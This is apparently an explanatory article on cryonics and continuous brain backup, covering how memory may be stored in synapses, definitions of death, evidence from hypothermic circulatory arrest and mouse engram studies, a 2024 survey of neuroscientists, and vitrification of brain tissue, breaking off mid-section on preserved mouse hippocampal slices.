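# Cryonics and continuous brain backup: how they would work and whether they could

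## Preserving a brain at death and copying it during life

Cryonics is the storage of a legally dead person at very low temperature, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in the hope that later technology can revive them. It is a form of brain preservation, which uses cold, chemicals or both to keep the structure of a brain intact. Continuous backup is a proposal with the same aim. Devices in or around a living brain would keep an up-to-date copy of its state, and someone would rebuild the mind from that copy after the person died.

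By 2024 about 600 people had gone into cryonic storage. Nobody has revived any of them or built a device that could back up a human brain. Most scientists who comment on cryonics are sceptical. In 2018 the Society for Cryobiology, the professional body for research on life at low temperatures, called it "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Cryonics and brain backup both assume that memory and character depend on the physical state of the brain, and that preserving enough of that state preserves the person's mind.

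### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches that collect signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage, and when it rises past a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about two milliseconds that travels along the axon.

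The spike reaches synapses at the axon's endings, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. Most synapses are chemical, meaning that the spike releases a small packet of molecules, which cross a narrow gap and shift the voltage of the next neuron. The stronger the synapse, the larger the shift. Learning changes the strength of synapses and also adds and removes them, which is why neuroscientists mostly look for long-term memory there.

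A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, many with 1,000 or more synapses, for a total of roughly 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* Mind Matters (2021) quotes an estimate by the writer Phil Jaekl that one cubic millimetre of tissue contains 50,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. The brain's volume is a little over a million cubic millimetres, so this density implies some 50 billion neurons and 130 trillion synapses, both within a factor of two of the whole-brain figures.

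A connectome is the complete map of a brain's neurons and synapses. At its simplest, it is a wiring diagram that lists which neuron connects to which. It is an open question whether such a diagram would be enough to restore a person, or whether the strength of each synapse and the molecules inside it would also be needed. Much else about preserving and copying brains depends on the answer.

### The two routes, step by step

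Cryonics is a chain of five steps, each of which has to succeed:

1. Death. A doctor declares the person legally dead, and only then may the cryonics team start.
2. Preservation. The team cools the body, restarts the circulation with a machine, washes out the blood and pumps in a cryoprotectant, a solvent that replaces water in the tissue and keeps ice from forming. Some newer methods begin with chemicals that lock the cells' molecules in place.
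3. Storage. The body, or only the head or brain, goes into the cold and stays there.
4. Repair or scan. Future technicians either mend the tissue itself or read its structure into a computer.
5. Revival. The mended brain starts working again, or a computer runs a model of it.

The computer model would be a whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe this as scanning a particular brain in detail and building software faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They say an emulation has to reproduce the inner workings that cause the brain's outward results, while a simulation need only match the results.

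Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives a rule of thumb for the storage step that every drop of 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions. Cooling to the temperature of liquid nitrogen halves it 22 times, so one second's worth of chemistry takes 2²² seconds, or about 48 days. By that rule, a century in storage does as much harm as thirteen minutes at body temperature. The real harm should be far smaller, because a ten-degree drop slows reactions more when the tissue is already colder. Cryonicists therefore worry much more about the first minutes and hours after the heart stops than about how many centuries revival might take.

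The last two steps are still only theoretical. Song, who helped invent one of the leading preservation methods, concedes that nobody knows how to revive a preserved person and that it may never happen. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who is "virtually certain" that mind uploading is possible, told Scientific American that it is probably centuries away.

Continuous backup puts death near the end of its chain:

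1. Implant. Surgeons place sensors in or around the brain of a living person; one proposal threads nanowires, less than about a micrometre thick, through its blood vessels.
2. Record. The sensors log the spikes of as many neurons as they can reach, for years or decades.
3. Store. A transmitter sends the log out of the body, and someone keeps copies of it in safe places.
4. Death. The person dies, of any cause and in any place.
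5. Reconstruction. A computer works out from the record what the brain must have been like, and runs a model of it.

This route is attractive because of its fourth step. A cryonics team needs a brain in good condition, but people often die at night, alone, after hours of failing circulation, or in ways that destroy the brain. A backup would survive a fire or a plane crash. However, the sensors have to work inside a healthy person without harming them, whereas a cryonics team can do things to a dead body that would kill a living one. The final step also requires inferring a brain from a record of its activity, which cryonics does not.

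### A record of activity is not a copy of structure

An electrode senses voltage, so one placed close to a neuron can detect its spikes. A great many electrodes throughout the brain would produce a record of which neurons fired and when. Electrodes don't detect synapses directly, so the connections have to be inferred statistically from this record. If neuron B tends to fire just after neuron A, A may connect to B, or a third neuron may drive both. A connection that rarely affected firing during the recording leaves little evidence that it exists. Similarly, a log of every car journey in a city would reveal most of its streets, but not those nobody drove down.

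By contrast, a preserved brain keeps its structure, but its neurons no longer fire. The structure includes the shapes of the neurons, the synapses between them and, if the method is good, many of the molecules at each synapse. A future scanner might read all this directly, but it would find no trace of what the person was thinking when the brain stopped working.

For some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases, stop the circulation, and warm the patient up again afterwards. Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death* reports full neurological recovery from temperatures of 18 °C and, in one case, 9 °C. These patients wake up as themselves, so their long-term memories must be stored in something that persists when the activity stops. This is the best single piece of evidence that cryonics is right to aim at preserving the brain's structure, and it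 counts against any backup that stores only spikes. It does not show how fine the lasting structure is, because a cooled patient keeps every synapse and very nearly every molecule in place, which is more than any preservation method can guarantee.

### Where the two ideas came from

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan, first wrote about cryonics in fiction. He had been recovering from war wounds for years when he wrote "The Penultimate Trump", which the magazine *Startling Stories* published in March 1948. According to Biostasis, the hero is a wealthy man who plans to be frozen at death and later wakes with his youth restored. Ettinger then argued for cryonics in a nonfiction book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. He privately printed a short version in 1962, and Doubleday published the full book in 1964, according to the Cryonics Society.

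The book joins "one established fact to one reasonable assumption", in Ettinger's words (quoted in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*). The fact is that enough cold preserves a dead body indefinitely, and the assumption is that medicine will one day repair almost any damage, including damage from freezing.

Ettinger had some reason for optimism, because in 1949 the English biologist Christopher Polge had frozen sperm cells and thawed them alive. But he was wrong to think that going from cells to whole organisms was largely a matter of scale. Song and Dever explain that a kidney fails after freezing and thawing, even though most of its individual cells survive, because ice crushes and tears the connections between them. In a brain, the connections are very likely what is worth saving.

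James Bedford, a psychology professor, became the first person to be cryopreserved on January 12, 1967, when the Cryonics Society of California froze him about two hours after he died of cancer. The society relied on clients' relatives to pay for the coolant, who tended to stop after a year or two. The society collapsed and its other clients thawed, but Bedford is still in storage.

The clearest early statements of the backup idea come from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He described it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay he first dated 1976, although readers usually trace it to his later book *Mind Children* (1988). In the essay, Moravec imagines a surgeon who examines about 100 neurons at a time in a conscious patient, writes a program that behaves as they do, connects it in their place and then removes the cells. Once the surgeon has replaced the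 whole brain, the mind is a program that can be copied to magnetic tape and loaded into another machine if the first is destroyed. The restored person lacks only the memories formed since the last copy. Moravec thought frequent copies would make personal death "virtually meaningless".

This backup is made after the mind has left its brain, when copying is trivial and the move is the only difficulty. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) includes two variants closer to the present proposal, because they build the copy while the biological brain is still working. In one, a portable computer worn like a pair of glasses monitors its owner for most of a lifetime, learns to predict every response, and takes over in a mechanical body when the owner dies. In the other, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and connects the cut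 ends through a computer. The computer relays the signals between them, learns from them, and gradually replaces the brain as it fails.

Neither the glasses nor the cable examines synapses. The glasses learn from behaviour, and perhaps some brainwaves, while the cable learns from the activity of one bundle of fibres. Moravec doesn't say whether such learning would produce an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, or only a good imitation. When he described the surgeon again in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, he gave the machine data on both structure and activity, using magnetic resonance for a three-dimensional chemical map of the tissue and antennas for the pulses among the neurons.

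The two lines of thought have remained separate. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, list cryonics and "digital immortality" as different methods. An *MIT Technology Review* feature, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), covers ideas from brains in liquid nitrogen to the futurist Martine Rothblatt's "mindclones", software avatars fairly similar to Moravec's glasses.

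### Clinical, legal and information-theoretic death

Doctors and lawyers use the word "death" for more than one thing. Cryonics begins with a declaration of death, and it looks absurd if that declaration means what most people think it means.

Clinical death is the stopping of heartbeat and breathing, which doctors can sometimes reverse with chest compressions or a defibrillator. Legal death is the status that allows relatives to bury the body and inherit the property. According to *What Is Death?*, most jurisdictions recognise it when either blood circulation or all brain function, including that of the brainstem, has irreversibly ended.

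The brain-based ground for declaring death is fairly recent. Until the 1950s, a person whose brain had failed soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. Mechanical ventilators then began to maintain breathing and heartbeat in such patients, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed "irreversible coma" as a new criterion for death. The rules still vary by place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes the case of Jahi McMath, whom doctors declared dead under California law in 2013 and again, on different grounds, under New Jersey law in 2018.

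Even the requirement that death be "irreversible" is applied loosely. When a patient has agreed to donate organs and doctors withdraw life support, surgeons wait before operating, usually for five minutes after the pulse stops, to be sure that the heart will not restart on its own. A bypass machine could perhaps still revive the patient at that point, but the patient counts as dead because nobody will try. Defenders of the practice call this condition permanent rather than irreversible. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that deciding not to intervene cannot make a living person dead.

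The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a stricter boundary in 1992. *Information-Theoretic Death* defines a person as dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. A person can be legally or clinically dead without being dead by this definition. A sailor whom a court declares lost is legally dead but may be living in good health on an island. A patient with a do-not-resuscitate order can be clinically and legally dead while a doctor could still revive them. After cremation, a person is dead in all three senses. Merkle compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window and stops working at once, though an expert can still recover the contents of its disk.

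The case for cryonics depends on this definition, because otherwise the people in storage are simply dead. Clinical and legal death mark the point where current medicine can no longer help or the patient has refused further treatment. That point has moved before and will presumably move again. Proponents argue that if the structures that hold memory survive for some time beyond it, cold can preserve them, and a legally dead person in storage is closer to a patient whom nobody can treat yet than to a corpse.

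The definition also changes what counts as evidence. A proper trial of cryonics would mean preserving people and waiting to see whether the medicine of some later century revives them, and Merkle (1994) admits that the results would come too late to help anyone deciding now. But if information is what matters, researchers can look for it in preserved brains today. Hayworth proposed such a test in 2010, under which a preservation method is good if every synapse in the preserved brain looks as crisp under the electron microscope as in a living one.

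This definition is an improvement, but the phrase "in principle" makes it loose. Merkle thinks information-theoretic death comes at least several hours after the heart stops, because the main structures of the brain remain identifiable for that long. But Song and Dever report that when the cryonics researchers Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf left cats without circulation for 30 minutes before treating them, electron microscopy showed extensive damage at the synapses. A defender can answer that damage does not necessarily erase the information, and that a sufficiently advanced technology might infer the original structure. That may be true, but the same answer could be given for almost any damage short of ash, and nobody has yet read a memory out of a preserved brain to show how much damage would make it false. Surviving information also does not guarantee revival. The McGill neuroscientist Michael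 Hendricks, quoted in Fortune (2018), called both reanimation and simulation "an abjectly false hope that is beyond the promise of technology".

Continuous backup stretches the definition of death further than Merkle did. His wording concerns structures in the brain, which cremation destroys. If a sufficient copy is on a server, the information survives cremation, and Moravec concluded in 1986, "You are not dead until the last copy is erased". Someone who thinks that a human being is a living organism will reject this, and may well reject Merkle's definition too, since the organism stopped functioning as a whole when its heart and brain did, regardless of what information someone could still recover from the remains. Microscopy can't settle this dispute about personal identity, but it can help determine which structures hold a memory and how finely a method would have to preserve or record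 them.

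## What would have to be saved

An engram is the lasting physical change in the brain that stores a memory. The German zoologist Richard Semon proposed the idea more than a century ago, and neuroscientists still disagree about what an engram consists of. Until they agree, nobody can say whether a wiring diagram would be enough to restore a person's memories. Neuroscientists have much less experimental evidence on the physical basis of character.

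### Memories that survive a pause

In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, mainly to repair the arch of the aorta, the body's largest artery. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) describes the procedure used by the authors' team at Yale. A heart-lung machine cools the patient to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes, while ice surrounds the head. At 18 °C the body's metabolic rate is 12 to 25% of normal. The team then stops the blood flow. In a series of 394 patients, the stoppage lasted 31 minutes on average and 66 minutes in the longest case. The morning after one such operation, a 78-year-old woman spelled Elefteriades's name forwards and backwards.

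Somewhat better evidence comes from *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (Percy, Widman and colleagues, 2009), which reported on 29 patients with mentally demanding jobs. The patients, and usually their spouses, rated how the patient had changed since the operation, on a scale where 3 meant "not much change". The patients' ratings averaged 3.01 and the spouses' 3.00, much the same as for 21 people who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest. This was only a questionnaire, and 16 of the 45 patients who received it never replied. But a spouse would have noticed if the patient had lost decades of memories or woken with a different character.

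Finer tests do find harm. *Cognitive Effects of Body Temperature During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Trial (GOT ICE)* (Hughes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found less grey matter and a thinner cortex after surgery, whatever temperature the surgeons had used. *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, a further analysis of patients whose arrest lasted under 20 minutes, found that about 40% had declined noticeably in at least one of five areas of cognition four weeks later. But the trial had no comparison group without arrest. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, a smaller study that did have one, found deficits in 11 of 29 patients with arrest and 13 of 33 without. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from major heart surgery and not from the arrest.

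Cryonicists also tend to be too sure that the brain is silent during the pause. Doctors judge this from the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that the EEG goes flat at anywhere from 7.2 to 23.1 °C, depending on the patient. At 20 °C, 75 to 88% of patients still show activity, according to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* found slow waves in three of the nine patients with usable recordings even while their circulation was stopped, which should quieten the brain further.

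Some, but not all, of the patients who woke up with their memories had gone through a period when their brains were silent, and the argument for a structural store of memory depends only on those patients. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) adds cases of people whose hearts stopped from cold in avalanches and who recovered with memory and personality intact. It also cites experiments in which worms and slices of rabbit hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, kept correlates of long-term memory after cryopreservation.

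Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins prevent an animal from forming a lasting memory if it receives them during training or shortly afterwards. If it receives them six or more days later, its recall is unaffected, according to a 1984 review that Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) cite in *What are memories made of?* An established memory therefore doesn't need a constant supply of new protein. But the drugs wear off, so these experiments can't rule out that memories are stored in molecules that the cell replaces slowly. An established memory may also still change, because recalling it triggers a new round of consolidation, the process that makes memories last, as BrainFacts' *The Search for the Engram* explains.

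### Triggering, erasing and implanting memories

Since 2012, neuroscientists have been able to manipulate individual memories in mice. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice whose neurons could be tagged when active. A tagged neuron makes a protein that causes it to fire under blue light. The researchers used a drug, doxycycline, to keep the tagging switched off until they wanted it.

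The researchers took the mice off the drug, put them in a chamber and gave them electric shocks to the feet. This tagged a small share of the cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. They then put the mice back on the drug, moved them to a different, harmless chamber and shone light on the tagged cells through an optical fibre. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, and largely stopped freezing when the light went off.

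The light had no such effect on mice that had never received shocks, or on mice whose tagged cells could not respond to light. It also failed when the cells had been tagged in a harmless chamber and the mouse had received its shocks elsewhere, so the effect was specific to the cells of the frightening memory. Mice froze about 15% of the time when one side of the brain was lit and about 35% when both sides were. Mice that return to the place where they received shocks freeze about 60% of the time.

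Other groups have done the reverse and silenced tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, which makes mice show less fear, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. The review also describes false memories that researchers created by reactivating such cells. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, created a memory without any experience. Instead of presenting an odour, they stimulated one small cluster in the smell system, together with nerve inputs that signal reward or aversion. The mice then sought or avoided the corresponding odour, although they had never smelled it.

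Most of these experiments use light to make whole cells fire, so they show which cells take part in a memory but not which feature of the cells stores it. In *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues came closer to identifying that feature by erasing a learned skill. They targeted dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on a neuron's receiving branches where most excitatory synapses sit. They designed a protein that gathers in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under light. After mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, the researchers shrank these spines, and the mice lost the skill. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that a different skill the mice had learned earlier was unaffected.

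This is the most direct evidence that particular synapses hold a particular memory, but it covers only a simple skill and a short time. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the erasure worked up to one day after training but not after two. Applying this finding to a human's childhood memory is an extrapolation.

A memory can outlast the ability to recall it. Mice forget what frightened them in infancy, but *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that shining light on cells tagged at 17 days of age brought the fear back at 63 days. A dying patient who cannot remember something may therefore still have the information in their brain. Preserving the hippocampus alone would not be enough, because *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* found that the engram of one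 memory extends over several brain regions.

The experiments don't show that continuous backup could work by recording only which cells fired. Liu and colleagues could trigger a memory once they knew which cells had fired, but they reactivated those cells inside the same living brain. That brain's connections turned the firing into fear, so a list of the cells would have been useless without it.

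### Spines that vanish in the cold

If synapses hold memories, preservation would have to keep the pattern of a brain's spines, not just their number, because learning both adds and removes them. Mice that practise reaching through a gap for food grow new spines in the motor cortex, and about half of these stabilise over eight days, according to *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*. With further training the mice lose older spines, until the total returns to its original level. *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction* reports that fear learning removes spines in part of the frontal cortex, and that when the mouse unlearns the fear, new ones appear next to where the old ones were.

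Even the pattern changes during life. In the visual cortex of adult mice, spines can last for months, but many change in length or width over that time, according to *Actin Cytoskeleton Role in the Maintenance of Neuronal Morphology and Long-Term Memory*. McKenzie and colleagues find this encouraging because, if memories survive such changes in a living animal, a preservation method should not have to keep every spine exactly as it was.

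Cold poses a harder problem. In a 2004 experiment by Kirov and colleagues, mature hippocampal neurons lost their spines when the tissue was chilled and regained them when it warmed up. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say the spines returned to the same locations, but the 2004 paper's title says that spines "proliferate excessively" on rewarming, so the tissue probably did not return exactly to its earlier state.

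Surgeons cannot inspect a patient's spines during an operation, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in a person at 18 °C. If it does, the spines cannot be the only record of that person's memories, because something else must survive to guide their return. A cold brain with missing spines might then have lost less than it appears to have under a microscope. Preservation methods would also be harder to test, because researchers would have to identify what survives and check for it.

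### Other places a memory could be

Several things besides the synapse may also have to be saved. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, affect how readily the neuron fires, and learning can alter them. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA and its packaging that influence which genes a cell uses. Myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, affects how fast signals travel and so when they arrive. A mesh of proteins and sugars, part of the extracellular matrix, surrounds some neurons. The chemist Roger Tsien suggested in 2013 that the pattern of holes in this mesh may store very old memories.

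Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that memory may use several of these stores at once and that some may duplicate others. Duplication would help preservation, because damage to one store would not necessarily erase the memory. But if each store holds a different part of the memory, a preservation method has to keep them all. A few critics doubt that synapses are the main store. Discover Magazine's *Do Synapses Really Store Memories?* describes a critique by the Austrian researcher Patrick Trettenbrein, who calls the synaptic view one of the dogmas of modern neuroscience.

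The best general argument for saving the connections between neurons is the speed of recall. People can retrieve an old memory in under a second, using brain regions up to centimetres apart. McKenzie and colleagues argue that only electrical signals through the connectome are fast enough for this. The argument shows that recall needs the connections, but not that they hold all the information, since ion channels and other molecules affect what the signals do when they arrive.

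McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard than a wiring diagram, which they call the "biomolecule-annotated connectome". This is a map of the brain's connections that also records important molecules, such as ion channels and the receptors that detect chemical signals. They don't think all of this information has to survive perfectly, because many molecules in the brain occur in correlated groups, and a future technician might estimate the missing ones from those that remain. Until someone reads a memory from a preserved brain, this is the safer standard, because it covers most of the candidates for what stores memories.

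### What 312 neuroscientists think

In 2016, a group of prominent memory researchers wrote that there was "a clear consensus" that engrams are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this with a survey between August and October 2024. They invited two groups by email and offered each participant a gift card, worth $75 for the first group and $20 for the second:

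- **Engram experts** had published on the physical basis of memory. Of 273 with working addresses, 33 replied (12.1%).
- **Computational and systems neuroscientists** had abstracts in the 2022–2024 booklets of a conference called COSYNE. Of 3,830 with working addresses, 279 replied (7.3%).

Only 230 of the 312 participants finished the survey. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not the specific questions, which should have limited how many people joined because they already cared about brain preservation. Still, nearly nine in ten participants came from one conference, so the results mostly reflect one part of neuroscience.

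The researchers have a stake in the subject. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston works at Monash University in Melbourne and has written a book in favour of brain preservation. Emil Kendziorra, of the European Biostasis Foundation, runs the cryonics company Tomorrow Biostasis. Andrew McKenzie, of Apex Neuroscience, also works for Oregon Brain Preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in their preprint a grant from CryoDAO, a research association whose board includes Kendziorra. The researchers chose and worded the questions, though their interests don't invalidate the answers, which are public.

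On the main question, 70.5% of participants agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Most participants said that extracting a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible if molecules are needed to work out how strong a synapse is.

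Participants were less sure that anyone could read a memory from a brain that is no longer active. In all, 45.6% agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, would in principle be enough to read out at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Someone can believe that synapses store memories and still doubt that anyone could read those memories from a map of the synapses, just as someone who doesn't know a disk's format can't read the disk.

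The survey participants then considered a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), which fixes the tissue with chemicals before cooling it. Assuming the procedure had gone perfectly, they gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Few estimates were near that median, as most clustered around 10% and 75%. The engram experts' median was 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group, but with so few experts the difference could be due to chance.

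The median estimate that a whole brain emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if the only activity recordings came from other members of the species. It was 62% with detailed recordings from the same animal as well. This suggests that a preserved brain and a backup might be more useful together than either alone. But the second question also assumed that the structural map was detailed enough to capture memory, so the recordings may not account for the whole rise.

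Participants also estimated when someone would first emulate a member of three species. The medians were:

| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are guesses about a technology that most participants don't work on. In the free-text comments, some participants called their answers about memory storage "wild speculation".

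### Passing states and lasting traits

No method that stops the brain can save everything in it. Psychologists distinguish passing states, such as anger, drunkenness or the thought someone is having now, from lasting traits, such as shyness, curiosity or a quick temper. Long-term memories, like traits, persist when brain activity stops. Brain preservation aims to save traits and long-term memories. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it will probably lose short-term memory, which depends more on the momentary condition of the cells.

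A revived person would therefore probably not remember dying. They might also not remember the hours or days before it, because new memories take time to become stable and a failing brain may never finish the process. The loss could be smaller, though, because some recent experiences may leave a physical trace even when they never become usable memories. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* describes mice that could no longer recall a brief experience one day later, until researchers restored the memory by shining light on the cells involved.

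Most people would not regard this loss as death. Patients routinely lose memories from around the time of an operation or a concussion, and nobody thinks a different person has woken up. States that last for decades are harder cases. An untreated thyroid disorder can make someone slow and depressed for half their life, and their family may think this is their character. If a future clinic revived only the brain and gave it a healthy body, that part of the person would disappear. The patient might be glad, as people usually are when a doctor treats the disorder today.

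Continuous backup, by contrast, would capture the activity behind a person's final thoughts and last mood if the recorder ran until death. But a memory that the person never recalled during the recording might leave almost no trace in it, even if the synapses that stored the memory were intact when the person died.

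## Cooling a brain without ice

About three quarters of a brain's weight is water. When that water freezes, the ice destroys much of the fine structure that cryonics aims to save. Cryonics organisations therefore replace much of the water with cryoprotectant and try to cool the mixture into a glass, which contains no crystals. This works for thin slices of mouse brain, whose synapses function again after days in storage. A human brain is much harder to preserve this way, mainly because of its size.

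### How ice damages tissue

When tissue freezes slowly, ice crystals usually form first in the spaces between cells. Ice is almost pure water, so the salts stay behind and the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated. This draws water out of the cells by osmosis, the flow of water through a membrane towards the more concentrated side. The cells shrivel while the growing crystals squeeze the tissue between them.

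In *Decompacting Identity* (2026), Mike Darwin, who ran the cat experiments with Jerry Leaf, describes the forces involved. In one laboratory model, the pressure between growing ice crystals was about 1,000 atmospheres at −15 °C, roughly the pressure at the bottom of the deepest ocean trench, and about 3,500 atmospheres at −60 °C. The model was not living tissue, so these figures indicate only the scale of the forces.

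Some of the damage may happen during thawing. In the 1980s the cryobiologist Greg Fahy froze rabbit brains that contained glycerol, an early cryoprotectant. He then dissolved the ice at about −80 °C, which let him photograph the tissue without thawing it. The ice had left large gaps. The tissue between them was compressed into bands, and its axons looked stretched but not obviously cut. The images were too coarse to show whether the synapses had survived. Similar tissue that Fahy thawed before photographing had wide empty spaces and what looked like shredded cells.

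Darwin is wary of defending cryonics by arguing that a frozen brain still holds information that thawing would destroy, because nobody can yet examine frozen tissue well enough to check. His micrographs of thawed cat brains range from torn tissue with a few recognisable synapses to tissue that looks blended. But those cats had gone 30 minutes without circulation and spent about a day on ice before they were frozen, so freezing was not the only cause of the damage. Darwin says that almost all cryonics patients today have ice in some part of the brain.

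### From liquid to glass

Cryoprotectants such as dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) and ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, bond with water molecules and make it harder for them to form ice crystals. As the mixture cools, it thickens, first to a syrup and then to something like tar. At the glass transition, its molecules move too slowly to rearrange, and the mixture becomes solid with its molecules still disordered, as they are in a liquid.

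*Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cryoprotectant mixture called VMP has an ice melting point of −41 °C and a glass transition at −128 °C. Ice can form anywhere between these temperatures, so the tissue has to cross this range quickly. To avoid ice, a rat kidney full of VMP has to be cooled faster than 2 °C per minute and warmed faster than about 50 °C per minute.

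Warming has to be faster than cooling because ice forms in two stages. Microscopic seeds of ice form most readily near the cold end of the temperature range, but they grow fastest near the warm end. Cooling tissue passes through the warm end before it has many seeds, while warming tissue reaches it with the seeds already in place.

Ice seeds can also form in storage if the glass isn't cold enough. *Physical vitrification and nanowarming at human organ scale to enable cryopreservation* (Gangwar, Han and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which the solution VS55 was stored for six months just below its glass transition. It then had to be warmed at about 100 °C per minute to stay free of ice, up from 50. Colder storage prevents this but may make the glass more brittle.

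*Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* (Pichugin, Fahy and Morin, 2006) compared freezing with vitrification in slices of rat hippocampus. Freezing severely damaged the slices, while the structure of the vitrified ones was generally good to excellent. The paper also reported the slices' ratio of potassium to sodium. Living cells pump potassium in and sodium out, so a cell with a leaky membrane or no energy soon loses its normal ratio. The vitrified slices reached 91 to 108% of the ratio in untreated slices. This showed that many of the cells were alive, but not that they could still signal to one another.

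### The harms that replace ice

Keeping ice out exposes the tissue to other harms. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, had to limit five of them:

- Toxicity: cryoprotectants poison cells, and they do more harm at higher concentrations, at warmer temperatures and over longer exposures.
- Shrinkage: when cryoprotectant arrives outside a cell, water leaves faster than the cryoprotectant can enter.
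- Swelling: when the cryoprotectant is washed out after warming, water enters the cell faster than the cryoprotectant can leave.
- Chilling injury: cold itself harms cells, even without ice, for example by making some proteins lose their shape.
- Cracking: glass shrinks as it cools, so if one part is much colder than another, the stress can break it.

Reducing one harm often increases another. Adding the cryoprotectant in small steps limits shrinkage but prolongs the brain's exposure to a toxic chemical. Adding it at a lower temperature makes it less toxic but leaves the brain exposed to damaging cold for longer.

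The hardest compromise is over how concentrated the cryoprotectant should be. German and colleagues used a mixture called V3, which contains DMSO, ethylene glycol, formamide and a polymer. They soaked mouse brain slices in it without vitrifying them, washed it out, and measured how much oxygen the tissue consumed. The reading was 173 for untreated slices, 140 after a 30% solution, 135 after 59% and only 80 after 65%. The 59% solution kept slices free of ice only if they warmed quickly, while the 65% solution did so even when they warmed slowly. A large organ warms slowly unless something heats it from within, so it would need the more toxic 65% solution.

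Very small samples can be preserved with less cryoprotectant. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes preserving organoids, tiny clumps of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. The final solution contained 15% DMSO and 15% ethylene glycol, plus sugar. That was enough because the researchers used a device that can cool an early embryo's surface by nearly 20,000 °C per minute. After warming, the organoids were about as electrically active as untreated ones. The experiment could not test whether cryoprotectant can be delivered through blood vessels or whether memories survive, because organoids have neither.

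### Mouse brain slices that worked again

German and colleagues, most of them at the university in Erlangen, Germany, cut slices 350 micrometres thick, each containing the hippocampus, from the brains of adult mice. They moved the slices through increasing concentrations of V3, starting at 10 °C and ending at −10 °C in 59% V3. They then laid the slices on a copper cylinder at −196 °C, which cooled them at an estimated 130 °C per second. After a minute they lowered the slices slowly into liquid nitrogen, because even tissue this thin would crack if it went straight in.

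The researchers stored the slices for between ten minutes and seven days, then warmed them at about 80 °C per second by putting them into a 52% solution at −10 °C. They then washed out the V3 in steps and added mannitol, a sugar alcohol that stays outside cells and limits swelling.

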